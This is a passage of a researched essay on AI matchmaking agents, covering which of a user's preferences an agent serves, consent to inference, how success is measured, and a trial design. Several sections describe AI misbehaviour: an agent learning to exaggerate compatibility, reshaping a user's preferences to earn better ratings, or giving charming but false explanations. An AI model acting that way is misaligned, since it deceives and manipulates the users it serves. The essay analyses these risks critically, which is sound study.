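Recent studies have done parts of this. *Happily Ever After?* (2026) used six waves of data from 5,113 people to study what singles expect from relationships. Those who expected more intimacy, such as affection and support, were more likely to find a partner and to be satisfied with the relationship, according to the University of Toronto, where Tayler Wells led the research. The study is valuable because it recorded expectations before the relationships began, but it concerns what one person brings to a relationship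 and can't show whether two people suited each other. *In What Domains Does Entering a Romantic Relationship Boost Well-Being?* (2025) followed 3,165 single people for six months, but measured their well-being, not their compatibility with a partner.

No published study appears to have followed people from before they first met into settled relationships, with enough partners per person to isolate the effect of compatibility. In *Toward a Science of Relationship Forecasting*, Gordon, Thorson and colleagues (2025) say that researchers still can't accurately predict whether two particular people will form a relationship, or how good it will be if they do. They compare the field to weather forecasting before modern measurements and computers. They propose collecting far more detailed data on couples, over timescales from moments to lifetimes, but aren't certain that even this would make useful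 forecasts possible.

A forecast about a relationship, unlike one about the weather, can affect the outcome. If an agent tells Ruth that she and Pete have an excellent chance of being happy, she may be more patient with him after their first argument, and the forecast may come true partly because she heard it. Gordon and colleagues say that researchers would have to track such reactions and include them in their models. A matchmaking service could do this more easily than most laboratories if its former users kept answering questions, since it interviews people before they meet and knows what it told them about each other.

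## Which signal the agent should serve

Suppose an agent could predict everything about Ruth. She is asking for Colin, but she would reply fastest to Marco, most enjoy a drink with Joel, be happiest with Pete, and choose Anders if she had more experience and thought about it more. The agent would still have to pick one of them. Better prediction can't settle which one, because the choice depends on which of Ruth's preferences ought to count.

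Philosophers and AI researchers have debated a general version of this question. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, her revealed preferences, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and moral values. Most of these have a counterpart in matchmaking.

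### What Ruth asks for

The best argument for following stated preferences rests on the user's authority and her ability to check the agent's work, more than on prediction. She has to go on the dates and live with the partner, so she has authority over whom she meets. She can also check whether the agent followed her stated preferences, which she couldn't do with a vector of 1,000 numbers representing her preferences. If she lists "no smokers" and the agent sends her a smoker, she can see the mistake and complain.

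Early OkCupid asked users multiple-choice questions and asked which answers they wanted a partner to give. In an article republished by Warwick Business School, Anh Luong, who studies business analytics, prefers that openness to the opaque systems of today's apps.

Taking people at their word can go wrong, as in Gabriel's example of King Midas. If Ruth asks for someone ambitious, a literal agent might search for high salaries when she meant a man who cares about his work. An agent that interviews her can ask what she means. A harder objection is that she may be wrong about what she'll like, since stated preferences predict attraction only weakly. But that doesn't give anyone else the right to decide what she is looking for. If the agent tells her about the evidence and she still wants ambitious men, it should look for ambitious men.

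### What she does

Behaviour can show what people want when they don't know it themselves, which is why Match Group likes to infer preferences from it. Economists have long done the same, a practice that IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, traces to Paul Samuelson's work in the 1940s. Behavioural data are also plentiful, and Ruth doesn't have to explain her preferences.

Many different preferences could produce the same behaviour. Ruth may reply quickly to Marco because she likes funny men, because she expects lawyers to ignore her, or because musicians are online at midnight when she is bored. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a record of someone's choices fits the theory that she picks what she wants no better than the theory that she systematically picks what she least wants. Even a rule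 that favours simpler explanations can't always separate the two. The second theory is implausible for Ruth, but a programmer can reject it only by assuming something about how people choose.

Even when an agent correctly infers a user's preference from their behavior, that preference may not deserve much weight, because people can click on things they neither benefit from nor value. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough to align AI with people's values, because those preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive.

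Justin McLeod makes a similar complaint when he promises that Overtone will have no "opaque, algorithmic feeds trained on split-second impulses", as SEXTECHGUIDE reported. A year earlier, while he still ran Hinge, he said that technology was getting to the point where "we can listen to you in your own words" (Nolan, 2025, *Hinge's CEO says dating isn't something people should leave up to AI*). That spring, Hinge had launched the recommendation algorithm that Match Group credited with 15% more matches. McLeod's position is reasonable, but Overtone has not yet explained what its system will learn from.

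His criticism also doesn't apply to all behaviour. Ruth takes a second to swipe, but she may think for days before agreeing to a third date. An agent could give more weight to choices that required more time or effort from her.

### How she feels afterwards

A rating after a date is useful because Ruth has met the man she is judging, and she may also have learned something about herself. Hinge's follow-up survey, We Met, relied on this kind of experience. But she is rating one evening, and most people who hire a matchmaker want more than good evenings. An agent that served these ratings would send her a series of wonderful talkers like Joel. It would learn more about what she wants by asking "Are you glad you met him?" and "Did he change your mind about anything?" than by asking her to score the chemistry.

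Predicted satisfaction is closer to what most people hope for in the end, and compatibility services such as eHarmony have long advertised it. In Gabriel's list, it most closely matches a person's interests. He points out that people disagree less about the core of well-being, such as health, security and good relationships, than about what it is rational to want. An agent that served Ruth's interests also wouldn't help her do something self-destructive.

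But satisfaction leaves out other things Ruth cares about, such as children, and it can also be high for bad reasons. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who have had few opportunities may be more easily reconciled to deprivation. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. A woman who has only known neglectful men might give nine out of ten to a man who ignores her, and an agent that maximised her score would treat the match as a success. To catch such cases, the agent would also need to ask, for example, whether she still sees her friends and feels able to disagree with him.

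### What she would want if she knew more

Reflective preferences seem to solve these problems because they correct Ruth's mistakes about the facts and about herself while still letting her decide what matters. Some philosophers have defended a similar idea for decades, arguing that what is good for people is what they would want if fully informed.

Gabriel raises two difficulties. First, somebody has to choose the filter that turns Ruth's actual preferences into her informed ones, so the agent would no longer rely on observation alone. Second, on David Hume's view of reason, a perfectly informed and logical person can still want to harm herself or others. Followers of Kant reply that reason also rules out some goals, but they don't agree on which.

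Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that there may be no fact about what Ruth would want. Learning that a man smokes gives her better information, but becoming a mother or moving to a farm may change what she cares about without making her new preferences any more informed than the old ones. If she would choose Pete before such a change and Anders after it, more thought can't settle which preference the agent should follow.

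*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes a different objection, that filtering can remove obviously distorted preferences but relies on outside judgements to identify them and doesn't supply a better account of what the person values. The paper recommends "thick" models, which keep the reasons and social meaning behind a choice. For Ruth, a thin model might store "ambition: +0.3", while a thick one might store that she admires people who take their work seriously because her father gave up on his. From that reason, the agent could infer that a devoted primary-school teacher might suit her. This is a good argument for interviews, which can record reasons that a slider can't.

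Relying on reflective preferences is risky because nobody can observe them. If an agent told Ruth "you'd choose Anders if you thought about it properly," she could never prove it wrong, and it could say the same about any man it wanted her to meet. The agent should therefore let Ruth do the reflecting. It can give her facts and ask good questions, then treat her decision as the best available evidence of her reflective preference.

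### The standard of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and reject preferences as the target. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so an agent should use preferences as information and follow the standards of its role. A general-purpose assistant should admit what it doesn't know about a person's wishes, help with hard choices without pretending to know the right answer, respect the person's values and allow those values to change, and respect other people.

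Choosing between Pete and Anders is a hard choice in this sense. One offers an easier relationship and the other offers children, and there may be no common scale for comparing them. An agent that scored Pete 8.1 and Anders 7.9 would be using a formula to make a decision about Ruth's life without telling her. It would do better to explain the difference and ask which man she would like to meet first, or whether she would like to meet both.

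This proposal's weakness is that it is vague. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they can't give a definitive list of standards and that society will have to decide on them. Still, matchmaking is a narrower job than general assistance, and the proposal fits the evidence well. None of the five signals is reliable enough to follow blindly, and each contains some information that the others lack. The agent should therefore aim at what Ruth would want on reflection, use the other signals as evidence, and let her make the final decision.

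### Conditions and guesses

As with Ruth's age limit, the agent may question a stated preference that is only a guess about whom she will find attractive, but it must obey a condition about how she is willing to live.

If a user says she wants a man over six feet tall, the agent could ask, "If you met someone shorter and really liked him, would you be pleased, or would it still be a no?" If she would be pleased, her height preference was a guess about whom she would like, not a requirement.

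### Children and religion

If Ruth says she will only meet men who want children, the agent must leave out Pete, even if every other signal favours him. But in the interview she said she wasn't sure, so the agent has no condition to obey. It still has a reason to raise the subject before introducing her to a man who has ruled children out. It could ask again after a year, since people change their minds, but it shouldn't ask every week in the hope of a different answer.

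Religion is similar, except that the condition may come partly from Ruth's family. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that other people's wishes can affect ours in two ways. Ruth might want a man of her own faith only to avoid a row with her parents, or because she cares about passing on the faith they gave her. Both are legitimate reasons, and an agent that dismissed them as outside pressure would misunderstand how most people choose. But some families coerce their children, so the agent can ask her privately whether she wants to keep the condition, and should then accept her answer.

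### A height limit she ignores

Suppose a user named Ruth insists on men who are at least six feet tall, but four of the last ten men she replied to on her old app were shorter. The agent could enforce the limit, drop it without telling her, or tell her that her replies don't match it. Telling her is best. Secretly dropping the limit might well get her a better date, but she could no longer trust the agent to respect her other limits.

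Ruth may also not know how many men the height limit rules out. Suppose that 15% of the men are tall enough, 30% are in her age range and 40% want children, and that these traits are unrelated. Of 1,000 men, 18 would meet all three conditions. Without the height limit, 120 would qualify. If she hears this and still wants six feet, the agent should obey.

Current apps can make the opposite mistake. As Luong explains, someone may tell an app that they are open to a wide range of ages and still see only a narrow range, because the app has learned from their past likes. They have no way of knowing that the app has restricted their choice.

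### A racial filter

In *Debiasing Desire*, Hutson, Taft and colleagues (2018) argue that dating platforms can reduce racial bias through their design without overriding users' autonomy. They object to tools that search, sort or filter people by race, because such tools make discrimination easy and stop users from meeting people they might have liked. *Redesign dating apps to lessen racial bias, study recommends* (Lefkowitz, 2018) reports that they cite research in which people who received messages from someone of another race became more likely to take part in interracial exchanges. If that is right, people's preferences depend partly on whom an app lets them meet.

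A later study, quoted in Global Dating Insights' *From Academia*, argues that people's desires don't exist independently of the platform and the culture around them. It therefore calls the usual reply, that romantic choices are too personal for a company to interfere with, a misapprehension. A company that offers a race filter, for example, has already influenced its users.

There is also a good argument for keeping some filters. Hinge says that removing its ethnicity preference would "disempower" minority users, who would have to search through the majority to find people with similar values and experiences. *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms* (2021), which simulates the kinds of changes Hutson and colleagues suggest, accepts that removing filters can make it harder for people to find the partners they desire. Ma and Gajos (2022), in *Not Just a Preference*,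 point out that some Black people prefer to date Black people to avoid racism. They consider this less troubling than a white user's refusal to meet anyone who isn't white, because it doesn't reinforce an existing hierarchy.

Companies have reached different conclusions:

| Service | Policy on race |
| --- | --- |
| Hinge | Keeps an ethnicity preference |
| Bumble | Had no race filter in 2020 |
| HER | Said in 2020 that it had never had an ethnicity filter |
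| Grindr | Announced in 2020 that it would remove its ethnicity filter |
| Hornet | Barred users from mentioning race or racial preferences in profiles, as of 2018 |

BNN Bloomberg (2020) reported Bumble's policy, and Taipei Times (2020) reported HER's. According to 404 Media, Grindr took weeks and several updates to carry out its promise.

An agent can pick up a racial preference from swipes as well as from filters. Ma and Gajos studied such preferences on a simulated dating site, where each participant judged five Asian, five Black and five white profiles. They chose photos with similar attractiveness ratings and gave each race the same range of match scores, which were based on what the participant had called important. When asked afterwards, 1,338 of the 1,907 participants said race had not been an important factor.

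Those 1,338 people still showed a bias against Black profiles when they used a swipe screen. When they chose only one of a Black and a white profile with equal match scores, they more often chose the white one. The size of the gap is unclear, because the paper's average bias score implies about 4 percentage points and its breakdown of the choices implies 10. In the averages, men showed most of the bias. The average score fell from .043 to .012 when other participants saw the profile's answers first and the photo and name last. Asking people to reconsider after seeing a match score didn't reliably reduce the bias. Most of the participants had never used a dating site and nobody was going to meet anyone, so real users may behave differently.

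Here Ruth's word should count for more than her behaviour. If she says race doesn't matter to her, an agent that learns otherwise from her swipes and sends her only white men is serving a preference she rejects. It is even worse to apply other people's preferences to her. According to Lefkowitz, a reporter found in 2016 that Coffee Meets Bagel showed users only people of their own race, even when they had stated no preference. The service should check for this by comparing how often it recommends otherwise similar men of different races. The agent can also describe a man before it shows his photo.

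If Ruth does ask for white men only, obeying her is harder to defend. She can turn down any man for any reason because it's her life, but that doesn't oblige a company to search by race for her. The service can refuse the instruction and leave her free to decline each introduction. This hurts the men she then turns down, so the agent shouldn't keep introducing her to people she is certain to reject. A Black user's request to meet other Black people is easier to justify, for the reasons Hinge gives. The company takes a moral position whether it allows both requests, only one, or neither.

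### Someone who keeps choosing people who treat her badly

Suppose Hannah's last three boyfriends all belittled her in front of her friends. She replies fastest to men like them and rates them highly after first dates. An agent that followed her behaviour or her ratings would match her with another man like them. This is the clearest case against relying on revealed preferences, and the first problem Gabriel lists with doing so is that people can have preferences that harm them.

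Hannah may like confidence, though, and three confident men may have turned out to be cruel. The agent could look for confident men who speak kindly about their former partners, and ask her what she noticed early in those three relationships. It shouldn't conclude that she wants men to treat her badly, because three relationships are very little evidence, and telling her so could make her blame herself for what the men did.

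Hannah might also ask the agent to protect her from her own choices. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. If Hannah says "never introduce me to anyone like Dan again" and six months later asks to meet someone like him, the agent has to disobey one of her two requests. A sensible compromise is for the agent to remind her what she said and why, wait a few days, and then do what she now asks. She could agree to the waiting period when she makes the rule.

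But whatever Hannah wants, the service should exclude a man whom other users have reported for threats or violence, because he is a danger to everyone it might introduce him to.

### When help becomes paternalism

An agent is paternalistic when it limits someone's choice for her own good. AIMM, an earlier AI matchmaker, gave men two to four people to choose from and women one at a time. It also encouraged women to continue with matches they doubted, according to Harvard's D3 Institute. Its founder, Kevin Teman, thought people needed more patience. He said some women had wanted to reject a man earlier, but the app had in effect told them to wait while it showed them more.

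Some attraction develops slowly, so Teman may have been right about a few of the matches. But the agent could have said so once and then let the woman leave. A delay puts the burden on her to keep refusing, which a dating service should not encourage. It is also hard to see why only women would need the extra patience.

Persuasion can be paternalistic too. Lefkowitz reports that OkCupid once told users they were "highly compatible" with people its algorithm considered bad matches, and that this made successful interactions more likely. An agent rewarded for successful conversations could learn to exaggerate compatibility. Its users might enjoy their dates more, but they would be choosing whom to date because the agent had lied to them.

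### An agent that changes what its user wants

So far Ruth's tastes have stayed the same, but a matchmaker also affects its users' tastes, because people learn what they like from the people they meet. Carroll and colleagues study what happens when an AI system can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy.

Suppose Ruth wants a serious relationship, but most men on the service want something casual. The agent can keep looking for serious men, who are worth 1 point each to her because the good ones are scarce. Or it can send her casual dates. At first these are worth −3 each, but after two of them she gets used to the idea. From then on, casual dates are worth 2 to her and serious men are worth nothing. The total value of 12 introductions depends on which version of Ruth does the scoring:

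| Who judges the introductions | Serious men only | Casual dates only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth as she is at the time of each one | 12 | 14 |
| Ruth as she is at the end | 12 | 24 |
| Ruth as she was at the start | 12 | −36 |

An agent that maximised her ratings as they came in would choose the casual dates, and so would one that asked for her opinion only at the end. Neither would need to be programmed to change her, because changing her would be the easiest way to get good scores. If the agent planned only six introductions ahead, serious men would outscore casual dates by 6 to 2. But short-sighted systems cause other problems, such as clickbait, which gets attention now and loses the user's trust later.

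Using only Ruth's original preferences would prevent this change, but it could also lock her into them. If she signed up wanting casual dates, the agent would keep arranging them and might discourage her from changing her mind. Carroll and colleagues borrow another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write.

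They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. Under their most careful proposal, the agent may act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no agent. In the example, the casual dates fail this test because the original Ruth would hate them. The serious men pass, but if the changed Ruth disliked them even slightly, neither plan would pass and the agent could do nothing.

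Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. A friend who persuades Ruth to try a date with a quiet man has influenced her, and she may be grateful. It matters that she knew what the friend was doing and could refuse. A matchmaking agent can meet the same standard if it tells her when it is experimenting and keeps her original wishes where she can read them. Every few months it could show her how her matches have moved away from those wishes and ask whether she is happy with the change.

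Users can also influence one another, because many recommenders suggest what similar people liked. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, this tends to make users' behaviour more alike without necessarily making them better off.

### How a mixed design could work

The agent could keep two lists for Ruth, both of which she can read and edit. One contains her conditions, and the agent never breaks them. The other contains its guesses about her taste, each with the evidence for it:

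| Entry | Where it came from | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-smokers only | Ruth said so and confirmed it | Obeys |
| Over six feet | Ruth said so, but four of ten replies went to shorter men | Asks before departing from it |
| Likes funny men | Inferred from her replies | Uses it and tells her |
| May want children | Ruth said she wasn't sure | Raises it when it affects a match |

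When the agent suggests someone, it shows Ruth which of her wishes he meets and which he doesn't, and she can correct any guess she thinks is wrong. Luong argues for a similar approach, and says that no dating app gives users personal feedback on how its algorithm responds to their behaviour. In her research on financial decisions, people who got clear feedback about their own habits and the AI's responses could help correct its errors. That is encouraging, but people may be less willing to hear that they only reply to good-looking men than that they trade too often.

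An explanation is useful only if it is true. A language model can write a charming reason for almost any pair, even if that reason played no part in the choice. The service can test an explanation by removing the trait it cites and ranking the candidates again. If the agent's stated reason for picking Marco is his sense of humour, but he still ranks first without that information, the explanation is false.

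Users might also edit the list to flatter themselves. Ruth could delete "cares a lot about looks" and then turn down one plain man after another. The agent shouldn't secretly restore the entry. It could tell her that she has declined seven of the eight men suggested since then and ask whether she wants to reconsider. To avoid annoying her, it should ask only questions whose answers would change whom it suggests.

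### Consent to inference

All this requires a great deal of information about Ruth, including things she never told the agent. She may agree to an interview about her hobbies and past relationships without realising that the service could infer her sexual orientation, her health or how lonely she is. Known's analysis of hesitations and laughter makes these inferences harder to foresee, since people have little control over how they sound.

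The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to information about a person's sex life, sexual orientation, religion, ethnic origin and health. A dating company will usually need explicit consent to use it, and that consent must be freely given, specific and informed. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the protection also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly. A guess that Ruth is bisexual, based on a story about a friend, could therefore count as protected information. In 2021 Norway's data-protection authority fined Grindr 65 million kroner under the regulation for sharing users' data with advertisers without valid consent.

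The regulation also supports parts of the mixed design. Users can ask for a copy of their data, have inaccurate data corrected and withdraw their consent. It is less clear how the right to correction applies to a guess such as "likes funny men", which Ruth might dispute but couldn't easily disprove. The regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and lawyers could argue about whether choosing whom Ruth meets is significant enough. In the United States, users' rights depend largely on the state they live in.

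The agent could ask Ruth separately whether it may analyse her voice, learn from her old swipes, or use her conversations to train models for other people. A single "I agree" at sign-up is a poor way to get consent for all of these. She should be able to refuse any of them and still get introductions. The agent should also tell her when it makes a sensitive inference, and delete the inference if she objects.

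Ruth's consent doesn't cover everyone she talks about. When the agent asks about her last relationship, she may describe her former boyfriend's drinking, his depression and what he was like in bed. He has never heard of the service. The agent needs to record that she doesn't want to live with a heavy drinker again, but it can do that without keeping anything about him.

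## How success could be measured

Most of the figures a dating company collects arrive early and count activity. Ruth's first year after signing up would therefore look better on those figures if she had 52 introductions, ten dates and no boyfriend than if she had one introduction, to a man she was still seeing at the end of it.

### Eight things a service could count

The measures below run from the ones closest to the introduction to the ones furthest from it.

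| Measure | What it captures | When it arrives | How a service could improve it without better matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match | Both people liked what they saw beforehand | Within days | Show flattering photos and oversell each person |
| Reply | Someone is willing to talk | Within days | Write the messages for them |
| Date | Both made the effort to meet | Within weeks | Book the restaurant and send reminders |
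| Second date | Both enjoyed the first | Within weeks | Favour people who make good first impressions |
| Relationship at six months | The attraction survived ordinary life | Six months or more | Admit only people who are keen to settle down |
| Satisfaction | How good the relationship is | Months or years | Survey only couples who are still together |
| Break-up | The relationship ended | Months to decades | Stop following couples early |
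| Wellbeing of people never matched | What the service did to those it failed | Whenever someone asks them | Turn away people who are hard to match |

Some of these tricks are good for users, such as booking a table for two students who would otherwise put off meeting for a month. But the extra date then results from the booking, so it is weak evidence of how well Ditto chose the pair.

Break-ups are the hardest measure to interpret. If Ruth leaves a man after two months because he has decided he never wants children, the break-up is probably good for both of them. A service could also have very few break-ups because it produced very few relationships.

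Companies have the least reason to study people who never get a match. Someone whom every candidate turns down, perhaps once a week for a year, may end up lonelier than if she had never joined. A fair measure would include people like her. One option is the share of all users who, a year after joining, are in a relationship they are glad to be in. A company could still inflate this figure by rejecting difficult applicants, but not by surveying only its happy couples. The company should also ask users who are still single how they are, since some may be content and others worse off than before they joined.

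### Marriages in Tokyo

Tokyo's city government publishes the number of marriages resulting from its matchmaking app, TOKYO Enmusubi. Since the app opened in September 2024, users have answered a questionnaire about their values and preferences, and an AI system has recommended partners. By the end of September 2026, about 17,000 people had registered and the app had led to 337 marriages, according to News On Japan's *Tokyo Spends Big on Matchmaking*.

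If both partners in all 337 marriages were members, 674 members had married, or 4% of those who had registered. Three months earlier, there had been 265 marriages, 16,000 members and about 36,000 applicants, according to ARY News' *AI helps hundreds of Japanese wedding* (2026). On the same assumption, 3.3% of members, or 1.5% of applicants, had married by then. These percentages also mix people who joined two years ago with people who joined last month and have hardly had time to meet anyone. It would be better to report how many of the people who joined in, say, October 2024 had married two years later.

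Even then, nobody would know how many of them would have married without the app. Members have to prove that they are single, pass an online interview and declare that they are looking for marriage, so they are much more likely to marry soon than the average single person. Citywide figures aren't a useful comparison either. *Tokyo reverses baby bust with AI matchmaking and generous subsidies* (Sim, 2026) reports that 79,481 couples registered marriages in Tokyo in 2025, 3,040 more than the year before. Even if all 337 of the app's marriages had fallen in that one year, they would have made up 0.4% of the total, and most of the increase would have had other causes.

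The government also counts couples in "serious" relationships, reporting 660 in April 2026 and 760 by the end of June. Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *東京都 知事記者会見* (2026), a set of slides from the governor's press conference, defines these as couples who have stopped receiving new introductions and stopped seeing other people. The count is cumulative, so it would still include a couple who split up in May. Newlyweds whose story appears on the scheme's website receive 8,888 reward points, up from 5,000, according to Tokyo Metropolitan Government slides from May. This is a sensible way to collect encouraging stories, but there is no similar reward for reporting a divorce.

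Tokyo could get a comparison group quite cheaply. It also runs matchmaking events, including a run and an evening at a zoo, and these often attract more applicants than there are places. The city could draw the places by lot, then ask both the applicants who got places and those who didn't, a year or two later, whether they had married. The two groups would have been equally keen at the start, so a clear difference between them would be due to the event. News On Japan reports that the city has so far been unable to track systematically what happens to participants after its events.

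### Three success rates for eHarmony

In August 2026, in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v eHarmony, Inc*, the Federal Court of Australia found that eHarmony had misled consumers about "free dating", monthly prices, automatic renewal, one-month memberships and cancellation. The case was not about whether the company's matching works, and the judge, Horan (2026), called evidence about how it developed its compatibility quiz and algorithm "fairly peripheral". The judgment therefore can't support a claim about whether the algorithm works.

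It does record what eHarmony's own data showed. Between November 2019 and June 2024 the company sent Australian Premium members an optional survey when their membership expired or they asked to stop its renewal. It received 120,685 responses, and about 20% of the people who answered said they had found a partner on eHarmony. That is roughly 24,000 people. The company could describe the result in several ways:

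| Denominator | Number | Share who reported finding a partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who answered the survey | About 120,700 | 20% |
| People who bought a Premium membership | About 259,000 | 9% |
| People who registered | About 1,318,000 | Under 2% |

The true figure for Premium members could be well above 9%, because more than half didn't answer the survey and some with active subscriptions hadn't yet received it. If all the missing people had found a partner, the share would be 63%. These numbers don't show whether successful people were more likely to answer, because they had good news, or less likely, because they had stopped reading emails from a dating site. The survey also didn't establish whether the relationships lasted or how many of these people would have found a partner anyway.

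Ditto at least gives a denominator when it reports that 20% of its matches became dates. But it doesn't compare that figure with the rate for students whose dates were planned in the same way with randomly chosen partners. Hinge could provide better evidence by publishing the answers to We Met, its survey about dates, which would be more informative than the 15% rise in matches and contact exchanges that its parent company publicised.

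### When a happy couple stops paying

Companies may have a reason not to measure success too closely, because a successful match can reduce their revenue. Suppose a subscriber pays $30 a month and would stay for a year if she met nobody. If the agent finds her a partner in the third month and she leaves, the company collects $90 from her instead of $360.

It can earn that back if Ruth's friends ask how she met Pete and one of them subscribes for nine months. A new service with no reputation badly needs this word of mouth. A large one that most single people in a city already use has less to gain from it, but can still lose members to a rival that works better.

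Other ways of charging change the temptation without removing it:

- Known charges $15 for a date, so it has no reason to keep Ruth subscribed. But it would earn $150 from ten disappointing dates and $15 from one good one, and it gains from making every man sound wonderful. Amata, another AI matchmaker, charged one user $20 for a date with a man she was still seeing nine months later. Some users of such services complain that the AI oversells the people it introduces, according to 정 (2026), in *이 사람은 어때?”…AI가 이어준 소개팅, 진짜 커플 됐다*, a Korean summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.
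- eHarmony sold Australians Premium memberships of six, 12 or 24 months and usually gave no refund to those who left early. It therefore lost nothing during the term if a member found a partner in the second week. It did lose the renewal. About 17% of new Premium members renewed automatically, for 12 months at the full price.
- Some Japanese marriage agencies charge a fee when a client gets engaged. This is closest to what the client wants, but it rewards an agency for choosing clients who would marry soon anyway and for hurrying those with doubts.

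Courts have begun to hear complaints about this. In February 2024 six users sued Match Group in California, alleging that Tinder, Hinge and The League used game-like features to keep people swiping and paying compulsively, although Hinge advertises itself as "designed to be deleted". Match Group called the suit ridiculous and said its business didn't depend on advertising or engagement metrics. A narrower proposed class action in New York alleges that Match.com attracts subscribers with their "most compatible" matches without first telling them that these cost extra, according to Law360's *Match.com Omits That Best Matches Cost Extra, Suit Says*. In the Australian case, the court formally declared the breaches in October 2026. eHarmony planned to seek leave to appeal some of the findings, and the court had not yet set any penalty, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court declares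 eHarmony breached Australian Consumer Law* (2026).

None of these cases has shown that a company holds back good matches. The only public evidence on this weakly suggests the opposite, since Hinge's new algorithm coincided with more matches and more paying users. An auditor with access to a company's logs could check this by comparing the predicted quality of a user's introductions in the month before a renewal date with those in the month after. If the better introductions tended to arrive just after users renewed, there would be reason to suspect the company of holding them back.

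### When the score itself does the work

Even an honest company can mistake the effect of its advice for its accuracy. ARY News reported that a user of the Tokyo app, under the pseudonym Skytree, told the government that the AI rates each match's compatibility at one of three levels. He said a high rating "will give you the encouragement you need" if you are unsure about meeting. His girlfriend's rating was perfect. If highly rated pairs marry more often, that could be because the ratings are right or because people try harder with someone a computer has recommended.

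OkCupid, which showed its users a match percentage, separated the two in 2014. It told some pairs who really scored 30% that they scored 90%, told some who scored 90% that they scored 30%, and showed others their true score. Christian Rudder, one of its founders, published the results in a blog post called *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (2014). He counted how often a first message grew into a conversation of at least four messages:

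| True score | Shown as 30% | Shown as 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 20% |

Showing a high score to pairs with a low true score added 7 percentage points, and having a high true score added 6 among pairs who were shown a low one. The algorithm had detected something real, but users' belief in the score had about as large an effect. If OkCupid had shown only true scores, it would have seen only the 10% and the 20% and could have credited the whole difference to its algorithm.

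In OkCupid's experiment, people were also more likely to send a first message when they saw a high score, so the conversations in each cell started from a different selection of pairs. Any trial of a matchmaking agent would need to avoid this flaw. An exchange of four messages also doesn't show that a relationship will follow. OkCupid told the users their true scores afterwards, but it hadn't asked for their consent beforehand.

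Liesel Sharabi looked for a similar effect on actual dates. In *Exploring How Beliefs About Algorithms Shape (Offline) Success in Online Dating* (2021), she surveyed online daters before and after they first met someone in person. Those with more faith in compatibility algorithms tended to report better first dates. She suggests a placebo effect, which fits OkCupid's result. But she didn't assign the daters their beliefs, and people who trust algorithms may simply be hopeful about most things, including their dates.

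A belief effect can still help people. If the agent's encouragement gets Ruth to give Pete a proper chance, she is no less happy with him for that. But a random pick with the same encouragement might have worked as well, and a company that doesn't test for this may spend years improving an algorithm that contributes nothing.

### Couples who met online

Two large surveys have compared couples who met online with couples who met elsewhere, with conflicting results. *Marital satisfaction and break-ups differ across on-line and off-line meeting venues* (John Cacioppo and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of 19,131 Americans who had married between 2005 and 2012. More than a third had met their spouse online. Of these marriages, 6.0% had ended in separation or divorce, compared with 7.7% of the others. Among people still married, those who had met online were slightly more satisfied on average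 (5.64 against 5.48). eHarmony paid for the study, and Cacioppo was one of the company's scientific advisers.

Marta Kowal and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love*. They surveyed 6,646 people with partners in 50 countries. The 16% who had met their partners online reported somewhat less satisfaction and less intense love than the rest.

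Both differences are small, and both could come from who dates online. Someone may use an app because she has moved to a new city, works nights, or has already met all her friends' single friends. She may also be more determined to marry than someone who drifts into a relationship with a colleague. Researchers can adjust for age, income and education, as Cacioppo and colleagues did, but not for every reason people use an app. The samples also differ, since one consists of Americans who married, while the other includes unmarried couples in dozens of countries and covers a later generation of apps.

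The comparison can't show whether a matchmaking algorithm chose well, because "online" covers questionnaires, swiping, chat rooms and games. Both studies also leave out people who spent two years on dating sites and met nobody.

In January 2018, Britain's Advertising Standards Authority banned an eHarmony poster in the London Underground that promised a "scientifically proven matching system". The regulator thought readers would take this to mean that studies had shown the site gave users a significantly greater chance of finding lasting love than they would have without it. eHarmony supplied research about the satisfaction of couples who had met through the site, but the regulator rejected this evidence because it didn't show how likely a new member was to become part of such a couple. That is a sound standard for any agent that claims to find better partners, and meeting it requires a randomised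 trial.

### A trial of an agent's choices

A service with enough members could run one as follows.

1. It recruits volunteers and tells them that chance will decide how it picks some of their introductions. Each states the conditions that a partner must meet.
2. It lists every pair in which both people meet each other's conditions.
3. It randomly assigns people to receive the agent's picks, picks by popularity alone, or random people from the list.
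4. It presents every match in the same way, with photos and a few plain facts but no score and no reasons.
5. After a date, both people privately rate it. They do so again three weeks later.
6. It contacts everyone after six months and after a year, including people who have left, and pays them for answering.
7. It compares the groups as it assigned them, and counts the introductions that people declined.

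The popularity group is included because an agent can increase mutual matches without predicting compatibility. Suppose there are two men and two women, and one of each is popular. The popular people get a yes 80% of the time and the other two 20% of the time, whoever is choosing. Pairing the popular people with each other and the other two with each other gives an expected 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 mutual matches, more than twice the 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 expected from mixed pairs. An agent that beats random pairing but not pairing by popularity may be a useful product, but that result doesn't show that it can predict who suits whom.

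Hiding the scores removes the belief effect, provided that the staff who collect the ratings don't know who was in which group either. It also removes the explanations that the real product offers. To measure what those explanations add, a company could split each group again and give half of the people a short reason for their match, which should be truthful even when the match was random.

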